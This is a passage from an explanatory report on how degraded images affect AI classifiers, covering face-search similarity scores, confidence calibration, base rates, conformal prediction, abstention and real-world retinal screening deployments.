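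A restored image may be sharp, realistic and wrong. In a face search, this could turn a false negative into a false positive. A blurred probe image often scores too low to pass the threshold, so the investigator gets no name rather than a wrong one. A restored version has clear features, and if they belong to an invented face, the search may find a real person who resembles it. A reviewer who sees only the restored image next to that person's license photograph would have good reason to think they match.

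People have made the same mistake by hand. Cuellar and colleagues describe a police officer who pasted facial features from sharper pictures onto a suspect's poor photograph and ran a search with the result, so the software looked for matches to a face that was partly someone else's.

Restored images can still be of some use, for example to help a person make out the general shape of a scene, as long as the original accompanies them. A restored image submitted for a face search should not count as better evidence than the original.

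A better camera position, more light or a faster shutter adds real information, which none of these repairs can do. When the image has already been taken, Bhatta and colleagues note that software can readily estimate blur and face size before a search, so an agency can set minimum standards and reject images that fall below them. People in the study by Merino and colleagues did no better than chance on faces with 10 pixels between the eyes, so passing a very poor image to a human reviewer is not a safe alternative.

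## What a confidence score means and when it misleads

Many classifiers show a number next to the label, such as "gun, 90%". Most people would read this as a 90% chance that the label is right, but some of these numbers are not probabilities. Reading them that way is justified only if someone has checked the classifier's numbers against its results, on images like the ones it now receives and at a similar base rate.

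### Similarity, confidence and probability

Users can confuse three numbers:

- A **similarity score** expresses how alike two images are, on a scale that belongs to one algorithm.
- A **model's confidence** is the part of 100% that a classifier assigns to its chosen label rather than to the alternatives.
- The **probability that a label is right** is the share of such labels that turn out to be right where people use the system.

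Face recognition produces similarity scores. Patrick Grother of NIST gave an example in *Face Recognition* (2026), a slide presentation. Several algorithms compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart:

| Algorithm | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | Strong match |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | Strong match |
| Cogent Thales, 2014 | 2521 | Failed match |
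| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | Failed match |

The failed NEC score is higher than the successful Paravision score, but the scores should be judged by how often pairs of strangers score as high on the same algorithm. Fewer than 5 in 10 million pairs do on the two recent algorithms, compared with 2 in 1,000 on the old NEC algorithm. The probability that a match is wrong also depends on the size of the gallery and on whether the person is in it.

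People are more likely to mistake a confidence score for a probability when the scale runs from 0 to 100. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses such a scale in its face matcher, Rekognition. AWS's *Rekognition face matching* reports an outside laboratory's test on sharp, well-lit photographs. Even in the worst of six demographic groups, only about 1.2 in a million pairs of different people scored 95 or higher, so a score of 95 does not mean a 5% chance of error.

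AWS's wording adds to the problem. One AWS page describes similarity as a measure of "how likely" two faces are to be the same person, then warns that even 99% does not guarantee a match. AWS's *CompareFaces* documentation uses the term "similarity confidence score". The UK's National Physical Laboratory is clearer. It calls the setting in police software a "face-match threshold" and defines it by how similar two images must be to count as a match.

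In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-matching software, Rekognition, to compare the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and got 28 wrong matches. Amazon replied that the software's default "confidence threshold" of 80% was unsuitable for public safety and recommended 99%, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Only about one in 480,000 of the software's more than 13 million comparisons produced a wrong match. But someone who read 80% as a probability would have expected at least 22 of the 28 matches to be right. Amazon has since imposed a moratorium on police use of its face matching in criminal investigations.

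A classifier that chooses among fixed categories works differently. Its last layer gives each category a raw number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 100%. For category *k* with logit *z*, the result is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If "gun" has a logit of 2 and "no gun" a logit of 0, the confidence in "gun" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88%. The two labels' scores look like probabilities because they add up to 100%, but the formula doesn't ensure that labels given 88% confidence are right 88% of the time.

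### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

A classifier's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its labels are right. Of all the labels it gives with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be right. Calibration is defined for groups of labels, so nobody can check it for a single label.

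To draw a reliability diagram, a tester sorts a classifier's labels for cases with known answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and plots the share of right labels in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many labels each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent a few labels or thousands.

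The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of labels, *M* is the number of bins, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in bin *B*. Suppose a classifier gives 100 labels at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 labels at 60%, of which 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points, and each bin holds half the labels, so the ECE is 7.5 points. The largest gap, which Guo and colleagues call the maximum calibration error, is 10 points. This error may matter more than the ECE to a police force that acts only on high-confidence labels.

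A confidence score can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still not help reviewers find errors. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and gives every label 80% confidence, its ECE is zero, but a reviewer cannot tell from the score which labels to doubt. Testers should also check whether right labels get higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure is the error-detection AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when the score separates right labels from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 when it separates them perfectly.

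A confidence score can be well calibrated and still barely separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) asked a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, to name foods in photographs and state its confidence. The stated confidence had an ECE of only 1.1 points, but an AUROC of 0.56, which is close to chance. The probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its answers had a worse ECE, 5.3 points, but a much better AUROC, 0.95. A buyer who compared only the ECEs would have chosen to display the stated confidence, even though the word probabilities were far better at showing which answers were likely to be wrong.

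### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become more accurate but less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, an old five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%. Training probably explains part of this. Once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still improve its training score by raising its confidence in those labels. The network then gives similarly high confidence to new images, though it mislabels them more often than the training images.

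Temperature scaling corrects the confidence after training. The developer divides every logit by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, before applying the softmax. With *T* = 2, logits of 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the confidence falls from 88% to 73%:

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0}} = 0.88 \qquad\qquad \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0}} = 0.73$$

The label does not change, because the larger logit is still larger after the division. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence instead, to 98% when *T* = 0.5.

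The developer chooses the *T* that maximizes the average log probability the network gives to the correct labels on images it did not train on. This takes a fraction of a second. Using this *T* reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a large network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%.

With only two categories, temperature scaling also leaves the images in the same order, from most to least likely to show a gun, so it cannot make the score better at separating guns from umbrellas. But it can change which alerts appear. If the system reports a gun only at 80% confidence or more, the alert at 88% disappears when scaling lowers its confidence to 73%, unless the developer adjusts the threshold to match.

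### Why calibration on clean images can fail on degraded ones

Guo and colleagues assume that later images come from the same source as the ones used to choose the temperature. Suppose that when the logits are 2 and 0, 73% of labels on clean images are right, so a temperature of 2 is correct. Blurred images may produce the same logits while only 55% of their labels are right. The system will still report 73% confidence, because the temperature doesn't change when images are blurred.

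In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested calibration on images with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave a low expected calibration error (ECE) on clean and mildly corrupted images, but the ECE rose sharply as the corruption got stronger. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, did best, though calibration still got worse with stronger corruption under every method. The networks in an ensemble tend to disagree about unfamiliar images, so averaging their outputs lowers the confidence. Five networks gave most of the benefit but need about five times the computing of one.

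*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent network designs were underconfident on clean ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6. Without temperature scaling, the recent networks' ECE fell as the images became more corrupted. Corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which brings the two closer together in a network that starts out underconfident.

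Temperature scaling removes that margin. For another recent network, EVA, it raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the second-strongest level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the strongest, compared with no correction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling also raised the ECE of models that classify satellite images once the images had enough simulated cloud.

A clinic's classifier may not have the margin of safety that recent networks show on ImageNet. When Hekler and colleagues adapted networks to images of skin lesions and then corrupted the images, calibration error rose along with classification error in both recent and older designs. They attribute the better results on ImageNet to training on huge numbers of similar photographs, and medicine seldom has comparable data.

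Calibration methods designed for images that differ from the training data can help. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) tested networks built for photographs on sketches of the same objects. Without correction, their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, exceeded 55%. The paper's method often reduced it to below 15%. Even with an error of 15%, labels given 90% confidence could be right only 75% of the time.

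Similarity scores have a related problem, because the false match rate at a given threshold also depends on the images. In an example from Grother's slides, images of two different people's faces, captured at 32 by 24 pixels and then enlarged, got a high similarity score. In the experiment by Cuellar and colleagues, however, heavy degradation reduced false positives above a fixed threshold. Both results may be correct for the algorithms involved, so a police force cannot assume that poor images will produce only missed matches.

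### Models that state their confidence in words

A vision-language model can state its confidence as text, for instance when a user asks for a number from 0 to 100. The model generates this number in the same way as the rest of its answer, so the number need not reflect how the model reached that answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that changing parts of a model's written reasoning usually had little effect on the confidence it then stated. The model's stated confidence in what the image showed stayed nearly the same in 64–73% of cases. Training meant to improve calibration raised that share to 70–79%.

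*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) attributes the inflated confidence scores to training models to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, which raises both accuracy and confidence.

*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with noise, blur and compression. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision correctly named the tag on the sheep's ear, with 95% confidence. After the researchers added some noise to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. On a set of 36 easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the images got worse, while confidence stayed fairly stable. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened more clearly on 29 hard questions. The tests were small, and the models are now old.

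A newer experiment found a much larger gap between confidence and accuracy. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, darkened 100 food photographs to 15% of their original brightness and added noise. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, but its average stated confidence was still 87%. Applying a temperature chosen on clean photographs worsened the ECE from 65 to 76 points. The model had been slightly underconfident on clean photographs, so the correction raised its confidence, which reached about 98% on the dark ones.

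The test itself may have caused part of the fall in accuracy. A day later, Ferdous's *Bigger or Cheaper?* reported 60% accuracy for the same model on photographs darkened by the same amount. That study chose its prompt differently and accepted correct answers in the wrong format, which may explain the difference. Even at 60% accuracy, a stated confidence near 87% would be far too high.

The model's internal word probabilities usually distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence did. Some of the evidence is weak, because 99% accuracy on 100 photographs gives only one wrong answer to detect. But with severe glare, the model made about 13 errors, and the AUROC was 0.91 for the internal probabilities and 0.69 for the stated confidence. In the darkest photographs, neither measure was clearly better than chance.

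Increasing a model's size improves its internal probabilities more than its stated numbers. With both versions compressed to 4 bits, going from 2 to 7 billion parameters raised the AUROC of the internal probabilities from 0.80 to 0.98 and that of the stated numbers from 0.61 to 0.69. Compressing the smaller model to 4 bits lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points but cut its internal AUROC from 0.95 to 0.80.

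Models are also overconfident about medical images, even without added blur or noise. Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, asked six models questions about brain scans, such as whether a tumor was visible and on which side. The models' ECE ranged from 27 to 40 points. The most accurate model, Gemma-4-12B, was right 67% of the time, and its average confidence when wrong was 97%. Stating 97% confidence is about 30 points too high for a model with 67% accuracy. High confidence in wrong answers does not prove bad calibration by itself, because a model that always states 97% and is right 97% of the time would also be 97% confident when wrong. A version of an older Gemma model adapted for medicine detected tumors better than the original but was slightly more confident when wrong.

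Patients' own photographs of their skin gave a similar result. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) asked three commercial models to rate their confidence from one to five. When the models gave a diagnosis the top rating, at least one of three dermatologists had listed the same diagnosis in 67% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 47% for GPT-4o-mini. Five out of five may not mean 100%, and the dermatologists often disagreed with one another. A more serious problem for a clinic is that the models' ratings for their first-choice diagnosis hardly varied. They averaged just over four on both easy and difficult cases and correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' own confidence (0.05 to 0.18). A rule that refers only low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore miss many of the difficult ones.

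All these tests used small, inexpensive or older models. The strongest current models may do better, but a buyer would need to test them on the images the system will receive.

### When the base rate changes

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score is accurate only for the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a developer tests a gun detector on 1,000 images of guns and 1,000 of harmless objects, so the base rate of guns is 50%. The detector labels 100 of the images "gun" at 90% confidence, and 90 of those show guns, so it is calibrated at that level.

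A school then uses the detector where 1% of objects are guns. For every 1,000 guns there are now 99,000 harmless objects, 99 times as many as in the test. The detector still gives the 90% label to 90 of the guns, but now also to 990 harmless objects. Only 90 of these 1,080 labels, or about 8%, are right.

The general correction uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its opposite. If *p* is the calibrated confidence at base rate *b*, the corrected confidence *p′* at a new base rate *b′* satisfies

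$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

In the example, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 1 to 11, which is 8.3%. The table applies the formula to two confidence levels that were correct at a base rate of 50%:

| New base rate | What 90% becomes | What 99% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 1.0% |

If the base rate in the school were 1%, the detector would need a confidence of 99.9% on the balanced test for nine in ten such labels to be right in the school.

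The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, so guns and harmless objects must each look the same to the detector as they did in the test. If the school's cameras are also darker, or its students carry musical instruments that the test did not include, the formula gives the wrong answer. The school also has to know its base rate. A clinic can estimate its own from past patient records, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) suggests, but most schools have seen too few guns to do so. Correcting with a rough guess would still be more accurate than displaying 90%.

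### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label and its confidence with a set of labels. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the right label, for example 90% of the time. The method works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one:

1. Collect 1,000 images with known labels that the classifier did not train on.
2. Record the confidence that the classifier gives to the right label for each image, even when it prefers another label.
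3. Sort these numbers from highest to lowest and take the 901st as the cutoff.
4. For each new image, report every label whose confidence reaches the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 30%. If the classifier gives a skin photograph 55% for eczema, 35% for psoriasis and 10% for ringworm, the set contains eczema and psoriasis. If it gives another photograph 95% for eczema, the set contains only eczema.

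The guarantee comes from a simple counting argument. If the new image comes from the same source as the first 1,000, the confidence in its right label is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,001. The chance that it is among the top 901 is 901/1,001, or just over 90%. Statisticians call the necessary assumption exchangeability: the new case must be like another draw from the calibration cases. In symbols, if *C(X)* is the set for image *X* and *α* is the accepted error rate, then

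$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Coverage, the share of sets that contain the right label, can miss its target by chance. If the target is 90%, coverage in use will usually be between 88% and 92% with 1,000 calibration images, and between about 84% and 96% with 100. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also warns that coverage in practice can fall below the target.

### How average coverage hides failures

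The guarantee holds on average across all cases, but not necessarily for each group. Suppose 80% of a school's images are sharp, with 95% coverage, and 20% are dark, with 70% coverage. Average coverage is 90%, but the sets for dark images leave out the right label three times in ten. If the school adds cameras in a poorly lit parking lot and half its images become dark, the average falls to 82.5%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how coverage drops when difficult cases become more common.

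Coverage can also differ between groups of patients. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined predictions about Alzheimer's disease and found that high coverage for the well-predicted majority offset low coverage for high-risk minorities in the overall average. These minorities included carriers of a gene variant linked to the disease. Adjusting the method for each group restored the target coverage for most groups but not for the rarest, some of which had fewer than 20 calibration cases. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports similar gaps in hospital data and proposes a method that does not require information about which sensitive group a patient belongs to.

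High coverage is especially misleading when a label is rare. If one image in 10,000 shows a gun, a system that always returns the set "no gun" would have 99.99% coverage, just as a detector that never reports a gun would be 99.99% accurate. A developer can prevent this by calculating a separate cutoff for each label, but needs enough images of guns from similar cameras to do so.

Blur and other degradation break the exchangeability assumption directly. In *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), researchers set cutoffs on clean images and then applied them to corrupted ones from ImageNet-C:

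| Corruption (severity from 1 to 5) | Sets with the right label | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 3 | 84.1% | 6.3% |
| Brightness, 5 | 74.6% | 10.3% |
| Contrast, 3 | 60.0% | 17.1% |
| Defocus blur, 3 | 50.0% | 26.8% |
| Contrast, 5 | 5.3% | 75.7% |

An empty set means that no label reached the cutoff. This gives the reviewer some warning, and a system could respond by giving no label. But a set that isn't empty can also leave out the right label. With moderate defocus blur, this happened for 23% of the images. With the strongest change in contrast, it happened for nearly four in five of the non-empty sets.

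Coverage can also collapse when no sets are empty. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney disease models on a new population and found coverage of 22% to 25%, against a target of 90%. One model gave every patient a set with a single label, which looks decisive, but the label was wrong for about three-quarters of them. The study recommends monitoring coverage as an alarm for distribution shift. This works only if someone later learns the right labels. A clinic may learn them from follow-up tests, but a police force often never finds out whether a search missed someone.

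Some methods widen the sets to allow for degraded images. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) used 1,000 clean images for calibration and 49,000 corrupted ones for testing. The standard method missed its coverage target throughout. Methods that allow for a shift had higher coverage, but all of them got worse as corruption increased. They also require the developer to estimate the size of the shift in advance. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) instead adjusts the cutoff using unlabeled images from the new setting. This reduced the shortfall on noisy images but made the sets larger, which leaves more of the decision to the reviewer.

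The more dependable remedy is to recalibrate with labeled images of the people the system will serve, taken with the cameras it will use. A dermatology clinic can collect a few hundred such images within months, but a school would have to stage them with replica guns, by day and at night, and the software might not score real guns the same way.

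## When the system should give no label

The system can withhold the label when an image is too poor or unfamiliar for people to trust the classifier's score. An image-quality check can reject images that are too poor to classify before the classifier runs. After classification, the system can abstain if the classifier's confidence is low or the image is unlike its training data. Someone then has to take a new image or make the decision another way.

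Users also need to be able to tell a withheld label from a negative one. A gun detector that only sends alerts is silent both when a corridor is safe and when the camera's image is too dark to show anything. It needs a third output, such as "image too dark on camera 14".

### Checking the image first

A typical check on a photograph of the retina has four steps:

1. The software measures properties such as sharpness, brightness and how much of the retina is visible, often with a neural network trained on images that experts have marked as usable or unusable.
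2. It turns these into a quality score and compares the score with a threshold.
3. If the score is too low, it keeps the image from the classifier and asks for a new one, ideally giving the reason, such as blur or poor light.
4. After a few failed attempts, staff send the patient to someone who can examine the eye directly.

Specialists call an image "ungradable" when it is too poor to judge, and they need a rule for deciding which images are. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) required at least 80% of the image to be visible, with a clear view of the blood vessels up to their third branching. The software in *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) sorts images into low, medium and high quality and withholds a grade only for the low-quality ones. The system in *Real-world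 evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (2023) prompts the user to retake a poor image but grades every image anyway.

A quality check can catch a badly focused photograph, a closed eyelid or a lens cap. It is worse at catching the loss of one small detail in an otherwise clear image. It can also reject images that the classifier would have handled well, since some damage that looks severe to people, such as darkening, may have little effect on the classifier's accuracy. Developers should therefore set the threshold by measuring the classifier's errors at each level of quality, not by how the images look.

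Some checks hardly work. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested a commercial program called RetinaLyze in 10 Danish general practices. The program shows green for a healthy retina, yellow or red for signs of disease, and gray when the image quality is too low. It never showed gray, although two quality controllers judged 18.6% of the same photographs ungradable, a figure that includes any image on which they disagreed.

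The practice staff were also supposed to judge image quality, but a few relied on the software to do it. The camera also displayed each photograph for only two seconds unless someone reopened it. Among the 62 poor images that Krogh and colleagues could compare with a later specialist examination, four were of diseased eyes, and the software gave two of those a green result. These numbers are far too small to calculate an error rate, but each green result could have falsely reassured a patient.

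### Abstaining after classification

The simplest form of abstention uses the confidence score. If the classifier gives "refer" 55% and "do not refer" 45%, the system can withhold the label and pass the case to a person. The right cutoff depends on how much harm a wrong label does compared with an unnecessary review. If the review does a tenth as much harm, the system should abstain whenever confidence is below 90%, because the chance of error is then above 10%. This works only if the confidence is calibrated for the images the system now receives. A clinic would probably want a higher cutoff for "do not refer" than for "refer", because missing a disease usually does more harm than an extra examination.

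Low confidence does not reliably identify unfamiliar images. A classifier divides 100% among the categories it was trained on. If someone photographs a curtain, software for retinal photographs still has to split its confidence between "refer" and "do not refer", and it may well give one of them 95%.

Developers therefore add a separate test for unfamiliar inputs. One common method works as follows:

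1. The developer runs the training images through the network and stores the list of numbers that each one produces.
2. The system computes the same kind of list for a new image and measures its distance from the nearest stored lists.
3. If the distance is greater than that of, say, 95% of ordinary images, the system abstains.

This can catch the curtain, a photograph of the wrong body part or pictures from a new camera. It misses cases where the network's numbers don't capture what is unusual. A retina with a rare disease, for example, may produce numbers similar to those of a healthy one if the network never learned to tell them apart.

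The test also produces false alarms. With the cutoff above, it would abstain on 5% of ordinary images. If school cameras record 100,000 objects, staff would have about 5,000 extra cases to review, compared with the roughly 109 alerts in the earlier example. A school would have to set a much looser cutoff and accept that the system would label more unfamiliar objects.

Some changes are easier to see in groups of images than in single images. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial at 12 London screening sites. Researchers monitored for distribution shift and adjusted the software's thresholds while tracking how many women it would recall. The software did not affect anyone's care at that stage.

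### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how well a system abstains:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases that get a label}}{\text{all cases}} \qquad\qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong labels}}{\text{cases that get a label}}$$

Coverage has a different meaning here than in conformal prediction, where it is the share of sets that contain the right label.

Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and then abstains on 200 cases that contain 70 of those errors. It now labels 800 cases, a coverage of 80%, and gets 30 of them wrong, so its selective risk is 3.75%, down from 10%. The error rate falls because the system abstains on cases it is more likely to get wrong. If it had picked the 200 cases at random, they would have contained about 20 errors, and the error rate on the rest would still have been about 10%.

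The 200 people without a label now need to be assessed another way, although the system would have labelled 130 of them correctly. Whether withholding labels reduces errors overall depends on how accurate that assessment is. If reviewers get 10% of the 200 cases wrong, they add 20 errors, bringing the total to 50, half as many as before. If they get 35% wrong, they add 70 errors and the total is 100, the same as before. Reviewers are likely to make more errors than usual on these cases, which are hard and often have poor images.

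Abstaining more often lowers the selective risk further, but usually with diminishing returns. The table continues the example with invented figures:

| Cases withheld | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 45 | 90% | 6.1% |
| 200 | 70 | 80% | 3.75% |
| 400 | 88 | 60% | 2.0% |

The first 100 abstentions remove 45 errors, but raising abstentions from 200 to 400 removes only 18 more. A vendor can advertise almost any error rate by withholding enough labels, so buyers should ask for the coverage as well. They should also ask which errors remain, since the last 30 could all be missed cases of disease.

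### Wrong labels that pass every check

Suppose slight blur has erased a tiny bleed from a photograph of the retina. The large blood vessels are still clear, so the image passes the quality check. It resembles thousands of healthy retinas in the training data, so it also passes the test for unfamiliar inputs. The classifier then reports "do not refer" with 97% confidence. Raising the confidence cutoff to 95% would not have stopped this label.

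These errors also occur with good images. After Krogh and colleagues removed every image that the quality controllers considered ungradable, RetinaLyze still missed disease in 3 of 15 images. It detects only red spots, so it could return green for a sharp photograph of abnormal new blood vessels, a sign of advanced disease. In the Indian study, the software accepted almost every image but detected diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina, in only 9 of the 34 eyes that had it.

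To find these errors, people have to check some of the cases that nobody has flagged. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician, a journal for eye specialists, describes an evaluation in England in which people graded every positive result and a random 10% of the negative ones. A sample of this size will miss about nine in ten of the errors, but people can use it to estimate how common they are.

### Google's software in Thai clinics

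Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina. It can lead to blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that results typically took one to two weeks, though MIT Technology Review reports that they could take up to ten weeks. Most nurses were comfortable looking for signs of the disease but could not tell how severe it was.

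Google's software could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes, and it had done very well on Thai images. But *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) had measured its accuracy only on gradable images, so the results could not show how often a clinic would get no answer.

Beede and colleagues visited 11 clinics over eight months to observe and interview nurses. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some pictures were blurred or had dark areas. The clinics also had to upload each image, and slow connections held up the line. One nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. while the clinic saw 10 people in two hours.

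At first, any patient whose image the system could not grade was automatically referred to an ophthalmologist. This meant going to another clinic on another day, which was hard for patients who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought the rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted.

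The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients an unnecessary trip, but it took up the time of specialists, whose shortage was the reason for using the software. The fieldwork also found that nurses could identify a positive case on the spot and refer the patient sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

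The fieldwork took place alongside a study of the software's accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports a prospective trial of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. The software detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, while the regional retina specialists who checked its work detected 84.8%. Both wrongly flagged about 5% of patients without such disease.

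These results are strong, but they are less informative about rejected images. The trial referred 31.5% of patients, a figure that combines retinopathy, macular edema, ungradable images and low vision. The trial also excluded people whose eyes nobody could photograph, the hardest cases for a screening program. The review in Retinal Physician reports that the software in this trial rejected 8% to 39% of images, but does not explain what the range covers.

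In a comment published with the trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) called several of the expected benefits "implied but unproven", including more objective decisions about which images are ungradable. They also pointed out that finding disease helps only if patients can then get treatment. Google has continued the project. According to HIT Consultant (2024), its model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide by October 2024, and the company was licensing it to partners in India and Thailand.

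### Primary care and eye clinics

Temple University in Philadelphia ran the same kind of screening in nine primary care sites and two eye clinics. The Hospitalist (2024) reported from a conference that 42.5% of the photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from the eye clinics. A trained ophthalmic photographer took the pictures in the eye clinics, while medical assistants took them in primary care. All of them had been trained on the camera, yet some photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains. The study's leader suggested that some staff were rushed or out of practice, and that clinics should keep monitoring each photographer's results.

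Newer studies report widely varying rates and frequent disagreement between software and people. In *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Joseph, Wang and colleagues (2025) screened 863 people in Australian general practices and diabetes clinics. In *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care*, Camacho-García-Formentí, Baylón-Vázquez and colleagues (2025) tested software at a Mexican eye hospital. The software looks for signs of glaucoma by measuring the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

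| Study and setting | No result from software | No result from expert graders |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues, Australian primary care and diabetes clinics | 13.4% of images | 15.6% of images |
| Krogh and colleagues, Danish general practices | 0% of images | 18.6% of images |
| Duggal and colleagues, Indian community health center | 0.6% of eyes | 7.3% of eyes |
| Camacho-García-Formentí and colleagues, Mexican eye hospital | 38.4% of patients | 21.4% of patients |

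The rows are not directly comparable, because the studies counted different things and the Mexican software had a different task. But they show that a low rejection rate can be a bad sign. In India, graders found 50 eyes ungradable, and the software flagged only 4 of them. The Australian totals are close, which is encouraging, but the software and the graders may have rejected different images.

A specialist setting does not guarantee usable images. The Mexican hospital used a portable camera without drops to widen the pupil, and the software gave no measurement for more than a third of patients. Junior doctors who examined the patients in person recorded a measurement for 95.4%. By contrast, *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reports that 99.8% of 1,996 images were gradable in a screening program that used one camera model under identical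 lighting. The other four were ungradable because of cataracts.

Many accuracy studies leave out rejected images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which about 31 studies had done so. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, 20 of them have ungradable images, and the software finds 72 of the other 80. A study that left out the 20 would report a sensitivity of 90%. The screening program as a whole would find 72% of the cases if those 20 patients never returned, and 92% if a specialist saw all 20 and recognized the disease.

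### Testing face-quality measures

Software can also score the quality of a face photograph before a search. NIST tests whether these scores predict failures in face recognition, as described in Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* (2025). Testers compare photographs of the same person and count how often face recognition fails to match them. They then remove the 1% or 5% of images with the lowest quality scores and count again.

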